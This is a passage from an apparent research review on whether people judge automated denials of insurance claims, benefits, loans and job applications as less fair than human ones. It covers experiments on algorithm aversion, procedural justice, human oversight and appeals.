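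### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in many ways, and no single difference can account for all of the results. Whether people are judging their own case or someone else's may matter, but it doesn't reliably predict whether they will favor the AI or the human. Treyger and colleagues' respondents rated a stranger's denial as less fair when an AI made it, while Choi and Chao's participants imagined their own denial and favored the AI. But Malin and colleagues' participants also imagined their own rejection, and they rated the AI lower. And some of the people who were less outraged by an algorithm's discrimination were judging what had happened to others.

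Known errors are another possible explanation. Treyger and colleagues cite research in which people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it performed better than humans. They suggest that their own respondents excused human errors but saw an algorithm's error as evidence of a flawed process. Their figures only partly support this. The penalty was larger in the hiring scenario, which contained no obvious error. The share who thought the human process unfair was 18 points higher in the benefits scenario, where the error was plain, than in hiring, while the share for the AI was only about five points higher. The scenarios differ in other ways, so these changes do not measure the effect of an error, but people clearly can consider a machine unfair even when it has made no known mistake.

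Some studies appear to disagree because some measure which decision-maker people choose in advance, while others measure how people react to a decision. Xu and Qi found in *Do Customers Exhibit Algorithm Aversion in Bank Loan Approvals?* that customers generally preferred human loan officers, but this doesn't show how an applicant would feel about a refusal. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* describes an online experiment by researchers at the University of Portsmouth and the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, in which participants preferred an algorithm as the decision-maker but were less satisfied with its decisions than with a person's. A patient who asks for a human reviewer might likewise be no happier with the human's denial.

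Most participants had nothing at stake. They read a paragraph, imagined a loss and answered questions, probably within minutes. Choi and Chao's students did have to complete extra practice rounds and still thought the AI was fairer, so that result does not depend entirely on imagination. But five rounds of clicking on dots are far less serious than weeks without treatment or income, and people may be content to take bad news from a machine when it is only a mild annoyance.

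Choi and Chao's explanation is that people in earlier research were trying to gain something, such as membership of an organization, so they paid more attention to who gave them good news. They argue that people in their own experiments already belonged to an organization and stood to lose something, so they paid more attention to who gave them bad news. If they are right, this would be relevant to policyholders, who are also in an existing relationship. But a bonus that an employee has never received could just as well count as a gain. In the unemployment scenario, someone lost out on a benefit to which they were entitled, and respondents penalized the AI heavily.

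The kind of failure people suspect may explain more. In a dispute between two coworkers, the obvious worry is that the manager has a favorite, and most people would not expect a program to have one. People applying for benefits have more obvious reason to worry that someone has got the facts wrong. When Treyger and colleagues asked respondents to compare AI and humans directly, majorities of those with an opinion said that AI makes less biased decisions and that humans make more accurate ones. People might therefore prefer a machine when they fear bias and a person when they fear mistakes. This explanation fits the workplace disputes and RAND's results, but it was drawn after the fact from experiments that differ in many other ways. A proper test would describe the same denial to everyone and vary both the decision-maker and whether the main danger was bias or error.

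### How far the results apply to insurance claims

None of these experiments involved an insurance claim. Unemployment insurance is the nearest substitute because each application has a correct answer under the eligibility rules. Pratt's case also resembles that scenario because the denial is wrong and, once she reads it, she has good reason to think so, since she knows about her foot. If she reacted like RAND's respondents, learning that a program had made the decision would make her more likely to call the process unfair.

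Job applications are less similar. An employer can turn down a qualified applicant because someone else was better, and the applicant can accept this without believing anyone made a mistake. Pratt isn't competing with other patients for a scan. She has paid for a policy that covers it under certain conditions, and the only acceptable reason for a denial is that she doesn't meet them. A reason like the one in Malin and colleagues' emails would not help her insurer. A specific reason, such as "no sign of nerve damage", might make her angrier by showing her exactly what the program had missed.

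Experiments on loans and prices are also imperfect comparisons for insurance denials. A bank does not owe a stranger a loan, and an applicant can try another bank. A passenger who dislikes the price of a ride can take the bus. Garvey and colleagues found that people are more willing to buy at a bad price from an AI, but this has no direct equivalent for a patient who needs treatment and already has an insurer.

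People may also be less willing to see a machine as neutral when the other party to a dispute owns it. In Choi and Chao's workplace disputes, the company was deciding between two employees. An insurer, by contrast, is deciding whether to spend its own money, and it chooses the program and sets the criteria. Patients who believe that insurers look for excuses not to pay may see the software as another excuse. None of these experiments varied whether the machine's owner stood to profit from a denial.

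Who delivers a decision can matter separately from who makes it. *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) compared human and AI communication in an experiment with 3,514 participants in eleven European countries. Participants thought human contact was fairer and AI contact more efficient, which casts doubt on the advice to let AI deliver bad news. Two of the three authors work for PAIR Finance, a debt collection company. The experiment tested communication about debts rather than denials, but it is relevant to insurers that have a physician decide and a language model write the letter.

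Finally, participants in these experiments knew whether a person or a machine had made the decision, but many patients don't. If Pratt's letter doesn't mention that software was used, that fact can't affect how she feels about the denial when she reads it. She might find out a month later from her doctor or a news report, and she would then be reacting to the concealment as well as to the software.

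## Why people object to machines deciding

Suppose Joan Pratt learns from her doctor that a program denied her scan, and this makes her angrier. She may believe that her insurer built the program to save money, or that software was bound to overlook the problem with her foot. She may also feel that nobody listened to her, or that a machine should not make such decisions at all. Researchers have tested several of these explanations, mostly in medical care, hiring and everyday services, but one set of studies concerns health insurers directly.

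### Maximizing a single outcome

Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, argue that people expect algorithms to maximize, meaning to pick whichever option should produce the most of some measurable result, such as minutes saved or money earned. People are happy with this in a route planner, but they object when the decision trades one person's interests against another's or against money, because many people think some acts are wrong even when the overall result is better. An insurer that refuses scans to hold down premiums might benefit its customers as a group, but Pratt could still think it owes her the scan.

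In Study 1, 707 online participants each read about one of seven decisions a health insurer makes. They rated how likely an employee and an algorithm each were to decide by weighing only measurable costs and benefits, maximizing concrete measures, or considering data alone. The algorithm scored 0.83 points higher than the employee on a five-point scale, and the gap was about the same for all seven decisions. The wording of the questions may have produced some of this gap, since "considering data alone" is close to what most people mean by an algorithm.

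In Study 2, another 706 people imagined that their insurer had started using an algorithm instead of an employee to make one of these decisions. They rated how likely they would be to switch insurers, from 1 (would not) to 5 (would). They also rated how much their feelings about the decision reflected their moral convictions, and how acceptable it would be to make the decision by maximizing.

| Decision | Likelihood of switching | Moral conviction | Acceptability of maximizing |
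|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to cover a prescribed medicine | 3.38 | 3.63 | 2.48 |
| Whether a customer qualifies for a plan | 2.94 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Which doctors to recommend | 2.68 | 2.87 | 2.84 |
| How much to charge | 2.57 | 3.02 | 3.05 |
| Which agent to assign | 2.11 | 2.22 | 3.12 |
| When to ask about renewal | 1.86 | 2.27 | 3.19 |
| Whom to send advertisements | 1.81 | 2.26 | 3.43 |

Coverage of a medicine, the decision most like Pratt's, provoked the strongest reaction. But everyone in Study 2 read about an algorithm, so the study can't show that people would have reacted less strongly to a new employee. Dietvorst and Bartels also acknowledge that they tried and failed to make the seven decisions differ only in moral content.

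Study 4 is the best test of the explanation. All 1,605 participants considered the decision about medicines. They read that the employee who used to make it had been promoted, and that either a new employee or an algorithm would take over. Half of them also read that the replacement would be trained to maximize "specific concrete measures of outcomes" by weighing only measurable costs and benefits. These are the average ratings for likelihood of switching, leaving out the 105 people who failed a comprehension check:

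| Replacement | No mention of maximizing | Trained to maximize |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

Training the employee to maximize raised the objection rating by 0.56 points, while the same training for the algorithm raised it by only 0.17, presumably because people already assumed that an algorithm would work this way. The gap between the two shrank from 0.81 points to 0.42, so about half of the extra objection to the algorithm disappeared. Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that the other half may remain because people expect even a trained employee to consider other things, such as moral rules.

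If they are right, Pratt would also resent a physician who worked to a savings target. She would probably not mind a program checking whether her policy was in force, because that question involves no trade-off. But the explanation fits some claims software poorly. A rule that refuses scans before six weeks of therapy doesn't maximize anything when it runs, although the people who wrote it may have had costs in mind. Patients who assume all software maximizes something would still object to it.

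### Missing what is particular to a case

The software missed Pratt's dragging foot, and many patients seem to expect this kind of failure. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), who studied resistance to medical AI, call this worry "uniqueness neglect". *Patients trust doctors over medical AI* (2019), an article from New York University, where Bonezzi teaches, defines it as a concern that AI is less able than a human provider to account for a person's own characteristics and circumstances.

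People who saw themselves as more unusual were more reluctant to use medical AI, but the reluctance disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalized. This suggests that the reluctance didn't come from a general dislike of machines, because the provider was still a machine.

The reluctance also has limits. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalyzed three of the experiments, in which participants chose between a human provider and an AI on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference. When the AI had the better record, average ratings ranged from 4.64 to 5.97, so participants on average preferred the AI. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, did not really dispute the data, but replied that they had never claimed people always reject AI. They had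 found that participants favored the better provider less strongly when it was an AI than when it was a second human.

Another experiment compared the AI's disadvantage with the effects of accuracy and price. Participants chose repeatedly among providers that differed in type, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60), and the researchers inferred from the choices how much each feature mattered. The average weights were −29.78 for an AI provider, 26.54 for accuracy and −2.24 for price. From these figures, Longoni and colleagues rank provider type first, with accuracy close behind. The weights for provider type had a standard deviation of 52.23, much larger than the average, so participants differed widely and some very likely preferred the AI.

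Pratt has less information than these participants had. No one tells her how often her insurer's program or physicians get cases like hers right, so she has no evidence of accuracy that could outweigh her doubts.

Uniqueness neglect can't easily explain RAND's results. The reluctance Longoni and colleagues measured went away when the care was for someone else, but RAND's respondents considered the AI's process much less fair even though they were judging a stranger's denial of unemployment benefits.

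A related objection is that algorithms reduce people to numbers, which could bother an onlooker as much as the person concerned. Newman, Fast and Harmon studied this objection in decisions about employees in *When eliminating bias isn’t fair*. They divide it into two parts, that an algorithm turns qualities into quantities and that it leaves out context. People rated an algorithm's decisions as less fair than identical decisions by a person, and their sense that the algorithm was reductive helped to explain the difference. Michigan Ross, the business school where Harmon teaches, notes in its account of the research that an algorithm can remove human bias and still seem less fair.

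People may object to calculation replacing judgment more than to calculation itself. In four online studies, Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues asked people to take the role of job applicants. Participants considered recruitment by an algorithm less fair than recruitment by people, with or without an algorithm's help.

Human claims reviewers can also reduce a patient to a few facts. The physician who signed Pratt's denial saw a short summary that didn't mention her foot. If Pratt objects to being reduced to "four weeks of therapy, criteria not met", her objection applies to the physician as well as the program. Patients with unusual cases are likely to mind most, and a letter that discusses the patient's own records is likely to help more than a polite but general one.

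### Having no one to listen

Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how a decision was reached, rather than of the decision itself. Dietvorst and Bartels note that earlier research found people's satisfaction with a decision often depends on the process as well as the result. *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024), published by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, applies six standard criteria to algorithms. People ask whether a process is consistent, accurate, ethical and free of bias, whether it represents the concerns of those affected, and whether someone can correct its mistakes.

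Representation includes what researchers call voice, the chance to state one's case before the decision. People might value voice because it could change the outcome. They might also value it as a sign of respect, even when they lose. A program can change its result in response to a patient's statement, so it could give people a chance to affect the outcome. It is much less certain that people would feel respected by a program that processes their words.

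None of the experiments on denials varied applicants' chance to be heard separately from who made the decision. Malin and colleagues' experiment comes closest, because all the applicants imagined answering questions in an interview, and only whether a person or a chatbot listened and decided differed. The chatbot's disadvantage on personal treatment nearly disappeared when the rejection email gave a reason, so an explanation apparently made up for most of what the chatbot lacked as a listener.

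Prior authorization gives patients very little voice, whether a physician or a program decides. Pratt's doctor sends in a form and some records, and the insurer's physician never speaks to her. If lack of voice were her main objection, she should be almost as unhappy with that physician as with the program, and happier with anyone who phoned to ask about her back. She might still imagine that a physician read her doctor's notes with some sympathy, which she could no longer do after finding out that no one had read them.

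### Lacking a mind

Some people may think that machines should not make moral decisions, however well they make them. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray attribute this aversion partly to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. On this view, anyone who decides whether another person gets treatment should be able to understand what pain is like.

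Bigman and Gray found that people considered it more permissible for a human than for an algorithm to make moral decisions. Dietvorst and Bartels note that this did not show whether the preference for humans grows with the moral content of the decision. They add that Jago (2019) found people expected more ethical results from human decisions in five fields, with no significant difference among the fields. A preference that is steady across fields could equally reflect beliefs about minds or a general distrust of software.

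Study 4 offers a rough check on whether having a mind is enough to make a decision-maker acceptable. Participants were noticeably more inclined to leave the insurer when it hired an employee who had learned to maximize than when it hired one without that training, so having a mind was not enough. The trained employee and the trained algorithm still differed by 0.42 points. That gap could be due to the algorithm's lack of a mind or to participants expecting an employee to sometimes ignore the training, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

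People's beliefs about whether machines have minds probably matter most when a decision calls for compassion, such as whether to refuse an expensive drug to a dying patient, and least when the policy leaves no room for judgment. Insurers can do little to address objections based on these beliefs, because improving a program's accuracy and explanations would still leave a program making the decision.

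### Opacity and expected mistakes

People often call algorithms "black boxes" because they cannot see how the result came about. They tend to think they understand how a physician decides, even though they can't observe that process either. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge) reports five experiments with 2,699 participants and traces the reluctance to use medical AI both to the difficulty of understanding algorithms and to this illusion of understanding how doctors decide.

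If Pratt has this illusion, she will think she knows roughly why a physician turned her down, when she knows no more about the physician's reasoning than about the program's. If she prefers the physician for this reason, her preference is not evidence that physicians' decisions are easier to examine. A fixed rule is easier to trace than a physician's judgment, but Dietvorst and Bartels note that with some machine-learning models, even experts often can't say how the program reached its result.

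People also worry that algorithms will make mistakes, which was the main concern among RAND's respondents. In its review of earlier work, *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) quotes one possible reason, that people believe human errors are random and algorithms' errors are systematic. There is some truth to this. A tired physician might miss one patient's dragging foot, while a program that overlooks symptoms recorded in unexpected places will do so for every patient whose doctor writes that way. But a repeated error also leaves a pattern that an auditor can find, and correcting the program corrects the error for everyone.

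Both worries suggest that patients would object less to an automated denial if the letter gave a reason they could check, at least when the reason was right.

### Higher stakes

Filiz and colleagues found that when more depended on a choice, people were less likely to use an algorithm, even though it clearly performed better. They had predicted the opposite because they expected people to choose more carefully when the stakes were higher.

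In November 2020, researchers asked 143 students at a German university to imagine running a business that offered one of six services. Each student chose whether an algorithm or human experts would carry out the service, knowing that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. Students received €2 for attending and another €4 if the service succeeded. The researchers decided whether it succeeded by drawing a card from a pack with matching odds. Choosing the experts cost a student 40 cents on average, whichever service the business offered.

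Students were more likely to choose the experts, the less reliable option, for services where failure would do the most harm. Among those whose service was driving, reading MRI scans or assessing criminal cases, 35 of 71 (49.3%) chose the experts, compared with 21 of 72 (29.2%) among those whose service was dating, recipes or weather forecasts. For MRI scans alone, 11 of 24 chose the experts.

The sample was small, and the services differ in more than their stakes. People are used to computers forecasting the weather and may be less used to them assessing criminal cases. The students were also responding to descriptions of the services, with no real customers who could be harmed. Filiz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova with a contrary result. It varied how much harm an algorithm's error caused, including wrongly refusing someone a job or a loan,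 and the size of the harm made no difference. The job and loan examples are closer to an insurance denial than driving or dating is.

The moral content of a decision may matter more than the stakes. In Dietvorst and Bartels' Study 3b, about 400 people considered six decisions, from who should get store coupons to which group a helicopter should rescue from a flood. They read that a person and an algorithm would do equally well. Those with stronger moral feelings about a decision more strongly preferred that the person make it, even after the researchers accounted for how important they thought it was. Importance did not predict the preference after the researchers accounted for moral feelings and the particular decision.

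The two explanations lead to different predictions for claims that involve a lot of money but little moral feeling. A homeowner might be fairly open to software deciding a dispute over a $40,000 roof, but not to software refusing to pay for a child's $200 inhaler. If people objected only because of the stakes, they should object more to software deciding the roof claim.

### Why people sometimes prefer machines

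The features people dislike in a machine can also be reasons to prefer it. Someone who thinks a program ignores personal circumstances may also expect it to ignore race, accent and weight. If Pratt suspected that human reviewers think warehouse workers exaggerate their back pain, she might prefer a program without that bias.

Choi and Chao's participants took losing a dispute better when an AI decided it than when a manager did, most likely because they saw the AI as impartial. In RAND's hiring scenario, Hispanic and non-White respondents penalized the AI less than non-Hispanic White respondents did. They may have expected prejudice from a human, though RAND's experiment did not test that explanation.

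Embarrassment could have a similar effect. Longoni and colleagues think many people would prefer an algorithm when the test or treatment is for a stigmatized condition such as a sexually transmitted disease, though they leave this as a question for future research. The same might be true of insurance claims for addiction treatment or mental health care, where a patient may not want a stranger reading the notes.

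A machine can have an advantage on impartiality and consistency, two of the six criteria for a fair process, while a person has an advantage on representation. Which advantage matters more probably depends on whether people fear favoritism or mistakes in that case.

People may also be wrong to think a predictive model is impartial, since it can repeat any prejudice in the past denials it was trained on. Patients who trust the model because it is a machine would then be less likely to notice the prejudice.

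### The machine or the insurer

Only one of these explanations, that machines lack a mind, is strictly an objection to machines. The others concern how the decision-maker works, and a person can work the same way. A physician can follow a savings target, read only a summary, never speak to the patient and give no reason. Patients who object to those practices would not be satisfied by a human who did the same.

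Many patients may object to the software mainly because they see it as evidence that the insurer wants to pay less, yet none of the explanations depends on the insurer gaining from a denial.

Study 4 helps separate the two, because it shows that people also object to an employee who is told to maximize outcomes. But every participant read about a health insurer, and Dietvorst and Bartels did not tell them which outcomes the replacement would maximize, which could have been patients' recovery or the company's savings. Since an insurer was going to weigh "costs and benefits", many participants probably assumed savings. The 0.56-point reaction to the trained employee may therefore combine a dislike of maximizing with a dislike of insurers that profit from refusing care. The reaction to the algorithm may also include this dislike of insurers.

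A better experiment would show everyone the same denial letter and vary two facts independently. Either a program or a physician made the decision. And either the company pays claims out of its own money and keeps what it does not spend, or it handles claims for a fixed fee and any money left over goes back to the members. Participants would need to know that the program and the physician had the same records and applied the same written criteria, because otherwise they would fill in the differences themselves. The researchers would then compare average fairness ratings:

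(physician − program, company keeps savings) − (physician − program, company gains nothing)

Suppose people rate the physician 4 out of 7 and the program 3 when the company gains nothing. Profit can't explain that one-point difference, so the difference would measure the objection to the program itself. If both ratings fall by a point when the company keeps the savings, the formula gives zero. People would then object separately to the program and to the profit, and replacing the program with a physician would remove only the first objection. If the physician's rating falls to 3 but the program's falls to 1, the formula gives one point, because profit lowers the program's rating more than the physician's. People would then be treating the program partly as a sign of what the insurer wants.

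The physician and the program could also get the same ratings when the company gains nothing and clearly different ratings when it profits. That would be strong evidence against a general objection to machines deciding claims. To test whether maximizing matters apart from profit, the researchers could instruct some physicians and programs to spend as little as possible and others to approve whatever the policy covers.

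## Whether human review makes a denial more acceptable

An insurer can keep its program and answer some of the objections by adding a person, who might monitor the program's results, sign each denial, make the decision with the program's advice, or hear appeals. Joan Pratt's letter could truthfully mention a physician in any of these roles, but participants in experiments have reacted much more favorably to some than to others.

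### A person who monitors the program

Yalcin and colleagues tested the lightest human role, overseeing the algorithm, in one of their ten studies on acceptances and rejections. Customers who knew that a person oversaw the algorithm still reacted less positively to an acceptance by the algorithm than to one by an employee, according to Rotterdam School of Management (2022), where two of the researchers worked. Knowledge at Wharton reports the researchers' advice that employees need to be actively involved, not just observe.

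That result applies only to favorable decisions. Reactions to algorithms and to people differed less for rejections, so human oversight had less of a difference to reduce. The study doesn't show how Pratt would react to a denial from an algorithm that a person monitors.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to judge a fictional process for approving either home or holiday loans. The descriptions varied in whether applicants got an explanation, whether a person oversaw the algorithm and whether applicants could contest the decision. Explanations made the information given to applicants seem fairer, and the right to contest made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made either seem fairer, whatever the loan was for. In an exploratory analysis, oversight seemed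 to make the process look less consistent and more open to bias. With 267 participants, the study could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

The overseer in that experiment checked only the cases in which the algorithm was unsure, according to a review of this research in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025). More checking may not help much. The paper also cites an experiment by Ruotong Wang and coauthors in which a person supervised every decision, and the supervised process again seemed no fairer than the fully automated one.

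### A person who signs or decides

A physician who signs a program's denials has more responsibility, at least formally, than someone who oversees the program. None of these experiments tested the effect of a signature separately. Researchers usually tell participants that a person makes the decision with a program's help, but not how much of the decision is the person's own.

Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who rent out properties to holidaymakers, then ran an experiment with 223 participants about a city government that looks for illegal rentals. Participants considered a human working with an AI system more able and more benevolent than an AI system alone, and probably more honest. Higher ratings for ability and integrity went with higher ratings for fairness. The researchers found no clear effect of whether the system used fixed rules or probabilities, although technical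 experts would consider that difference important.

Nagtegaal, whose work the same review describes, studied how public employees react to managers' decisions about them. For simple tasks, employees could see the procedure as fairer when a person evaluated the program's output before deciding. For complex tasks, combining the program with human judgment had an advantage only when participants saw the alternatives side by side. Pratt gets only one letter, with nothing to compare it to, so experiments that show people two systems together may exaggerate how much she would care about the reviewer's role.

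People who receive advice before making a decision do not decide independently of it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found that incorrect advice from a supposed AI system affected people's judgments of criminal defendants.

### A person who hears the appeal

The evidence on appeals is mixed. In a 2023 experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, participants rated a loan decision process as fairer when applicants could contest the decision, but some still gave it low ratings for applicants' voice and influence over the outcome. Vaccaro and coauthors, whom they cite, tested several appeal designs and found that none made the process seem fairer. Dong and colleagues found that promising redress did not make UK participants more willing to let a program decide.

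Patients might care more about how an appeal works than about who hears it. Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, found that rejected loan applicants gave more weight to the type and speed of a review than to the reviewer's identity. They compared kinds of review only with each other, so their results don't show how much better any appeal is than none.

People who prefer a human reviewer may be hoping for someone they can persuade. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, argue that people want control over a decision because it improves their chances, and that they expect a human reviewer to be easier to influence than an algorithm. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives also preferred human review more strongly. Pratt has a good reason to want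 a reviewer she can influence, because she knows about her foot. But a patient with a weak claim would want the same thing, so people who prefer human review don't necessarily want accurate decisions.

Most of this research measures how people feel about being offered an appeal. A patient who appeals, waits three weeks and loses again might think less of the process than one who could not appeal.

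### Choosing between hiring systems

If people value an appeal only because it might correct a mistake, they should value it more when mistakes are common. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested this in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* with a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between options that differ in several features. Researchers set each feature independently at random, so they can estimate how much each one affects the choice.

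The participants were 1,919 job seekers in the United States, three-quarters of whom said an AI had evaluated them before. Each made eight choices between two hiring systems. The systems wrongly rejected about 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. The AI either decided alone, made suggestions to a human who decided, or screened applicants first and left a human to decide among those who passed. The systems also varied in whether they included a meaningful explanation, human re-review after a rejection (an appeal), the option of a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out) or an independent bias audit.

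Respondents chose systems 32% of the time when the AI decided alone and 60% of the time when a human decided using the AI's suggestions. The table shows how much each feature changed the chance that respondents would choose a system, on average, with the other features varying at random. The last column shows how much that effect changed when the error rate rose from 10% to 30%.

| Feature | Effect on choice (percentage points) | Change in effect at the higher error rate |
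|---|---|---|
| AI suggests, human decides | +28.7 | – |
| AI screens first, human decides | +25.7 | – |
| Either human arrangement | +27.2 | −4.6 |
| Appeal | +15.6 | +0.1 |
| Opt-out | +12.9 | +0.5 |
| Explanation | +12.8 | +1.0 |
| Bias audit | +6.8 | +1.2 |
| Error rate of 10% instead of 30% | +28.5 | – |

Applicants valued an appeal almost exactly the same whether the error rate was 10% or 30%. If they had cared only about correcting mistakes, they should have valued it considerably more at the higher rate. For example, if 1,000 qualified people applied and appeals reversed half of all wrongful rejections, appeals would reverse 50 rejections at a 10% error rate and 150 at 30%.

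Wang and colleagues committed in advance to an equivalence test, because failing to detect a change doesn't prove that nothing changed. They would treat a change as negligible only if its 90% confidence interval lay entirely within five points of zero. The interval for the appeal ran from −2.0 to +2.2 points, well within that limit. The opt-out and the bias audit also passed, as did the explanation in a separate analysis.

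If respondents valued human involvement because humans correct errors, its effect should have grown with the system's error rate. The effect was 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%, so if anything it shrank when the system made the most mistakes. But the decline was not significant when the researchers used a different statistical model, so it may not be real.

Wang and colleagues consider the results consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake, for instance because giving applicants a right to appeal shows them respect. They add that respondents may instead have doubted that appeals would work in a system that made so many mistakes, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate.

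Respondents may also have judged each row of the comparison as a separate plus or minus. Someone who did this would value an appeal equally at every error rate, even if they wanted it only to correct errors. The average payment and hourly rate imply that respondents spent about five minutes on the whole survey, including eight comparisons and ratings of all 16 systems. The result is therefore better evidence against a simple error-correction theory than for any particular alternative.

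Respondents also chose between systems before anyone had rejected them, whereas Pratt is reacting to a denial she has already received. On separate five-point questions, respondents rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring at 3.24 on average, but the legitimacy of such hiring at 2.85. About 8% doubted its legitimacy and intended to apply anyway. Patients have even less freedom to go elsewhere, so staying with an insurer is poor evidence that they think its process is legitimate.

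### Reasons, hearings and error rates

Giving people a hearing and a decision they can understand may make a denial more acceptable by about as much as replacing the machine with a person. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked Americans to judge cases in which a man always lost. In the first study, 1,710 people read about a refund, bail or a prison sentence. In the second, 5,086 read only about bail. Either a human or an algorithm decided, with or without a hearing. The decision was either easy to trace through a flowchart or too complex to describe in simple terms. When an algorithm held the hearing, the man spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.

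In the second study, participants rated the procedure 0.58 points less fair on a seven-point scale when an algorithm decided instead of a human judge. A hearing raised the rating by 0.29 points and an understandable decision raised it by 0.30, and these increases did not clearly differ between human and algorithmic judges. An algorithm that offered both got about the same rating as a human judge who offered neither.

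A human judge who also offered both would still have seemed fairer. For prior authorization, however, the realistic comparison is with the weaker human process, because the insurer's physician never speaks to Pratt and the letter she receives may explain very little. A program that asked about her symptoms and showed which criterion she had not met might well seem as fair to her as that physician does.

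The refund case resembles an insurance claim more than the bail case does. John believed a $2,500 camera had arrived damaged, and the seller refused to pay under its own refund policy. The algorithm's disadvantage was 0.35 points in this case and 0.47 across all three cases. The differences between cases were not statistically significant, so the higher stakes of a prison sentence did not clearly make people more opposed to an algorithm.

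The hearing is also the closest these experiments come to testing a chance to add facts. John lost even with a hearing, so its effect on fairness ratings did not come from a better outcome. Giving Pratt a chance to mention her foot could change the decision, which is a much stronger reason to offer it than the effect on fairness ratings.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, human involvement added 27.2 points, and the effects of an appeal and an explanation add up to 28.4. In both experiments, a human decision-maker had a larger effect than any single procedural feature, but about the same effect as two features together. However, one experiment measured choices and the other measured ratings. Wang and colleagues also warn against treating their estimates as exchange rates between features.

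The job-seeker study's finding on human involvement seems to conflict with that of Yurrita and colleagues, who found no benefit from human oversight. The human's role probably explains much of the difference, because job seekers were choosing systems in which a human made decisions, while in the loan study a human only supervised. Job seekers also saw two systems side by side and had to choose one. Malin and colleagues' study of rejection emails showed that an explanation can also make up for much of a human's absence.

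Lowering the error rate affected job seekers as much as human involvement did, but only when the rate fell from 30% to 10%. An insurer whose program already makes few mistakes has less room to win people over this way, and it would also have to persuade them that its figures were true. Chen and colleagues described both the human and the algorithm as highly accurate, yet participants still seemed to expect more mistakes from the algorithm. They estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the fairness gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective for 12%, and beliefs about whether John felt he had a voice for only 2%. These shares depend on strong assumptions that the researchers could not check.

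Expected mistakes are a weaker explanation for the preference for humans in the hiring experiment, because respondents saw an error rate for every system, including those in which a human decided. Respondents who believed these rates had no reason to expect fewer wrongful rejections from a human, so those who preferred a human either had other reasons or didn't believe the rates.

### Reassurance without real review

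Patients can react only to what they know about a review. If Pratt's letter says that a physician reviewed her request, she will read the same words whether the physician spent ten minutes on her chart or ten seconds on the summary. A nominal review would then raise acceptance as much as a real one until someone exposed it, and it would cost the insurer far less. Even if patients saw the process as highly legitimate, that would not show whether the reviewer could catch a mistake.

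None of these experiments compared nominal review with real review of the same denial. Wang and colleagues described features only as available or unavailable, so a respondent who wanted an appeal could imagine a careful one. Their closest comparison involved an arrangement in which the AI screened applicants first, and the human never saw the people it rejected and could not correct those rejections. Respondents valued this almost as much as an arrangement in which the human decided on the AI's suggestions (25.7 points compared with 28.7), and the difference did not grow as wrongful rejections became more common. The short label on the screen did not explain this limitation, so many respondents may have missed it, and patients could just as easily miss it in a letter.

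Older research also suggests that people can value having a say that has little or no effect on the outcome. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) in which people considered a procedure fairer if they had a chance to speak, even when it came too late to affect the decision. They also cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), who found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust it, even when the adjustment was too small to improve the forecast much.

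A company may be able to improve customers' reactions without having a person decide. In Yalcin and colleagues' study of applications to a country club, applicants accepted by an algorithm with a cartoon face and the name Sam felt about as positive as those accepted by a real employee named Sam, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Like the passive oversight result, this finding concerns acceptances, and a friendly cartoon might only annoy someone whose insurer had refused a scan. Customers also assume a human decided when a company doesn't mention who did, according to Rotterdam School of Management, so saying nothing can have a similar effect.

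The results on oversight are more encouraging, because they suggest that human involvement doesn't always reassure people. Participants gave little or no credit to a person who only supervised. But the researchers had told them what that person did, and an insurer has no reason to disclose that its physician only skims summaries.

A direct test would show all participants a denial signed by a physician and vary the description of her review. One group would read that she examined the full chart and regularly overrules the program. A second would read that she signed forty denials that morning and has never overruled it. A third would read only that she reviewed the request. If the third group rated the denial about as fair as the first did, and the second rated it much less fair, then people told only that a physician reviewed the request would be giving the denial trust that only a proper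 review deserves.

Review can make reviewers too confident. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had 292 people, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, act as decision-makers. Participants predicted American students' percentile ranks on a math test and earned more for accuracy. They could choose to get estimates from an algorithm or from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it.

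Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they could not change its estimates, and about 73% of the time when they could. Those who could make changes were also more confident in their predictions (48 out of 100, compared with 41). But their predictions were slightly worse, missing the true rank by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4.

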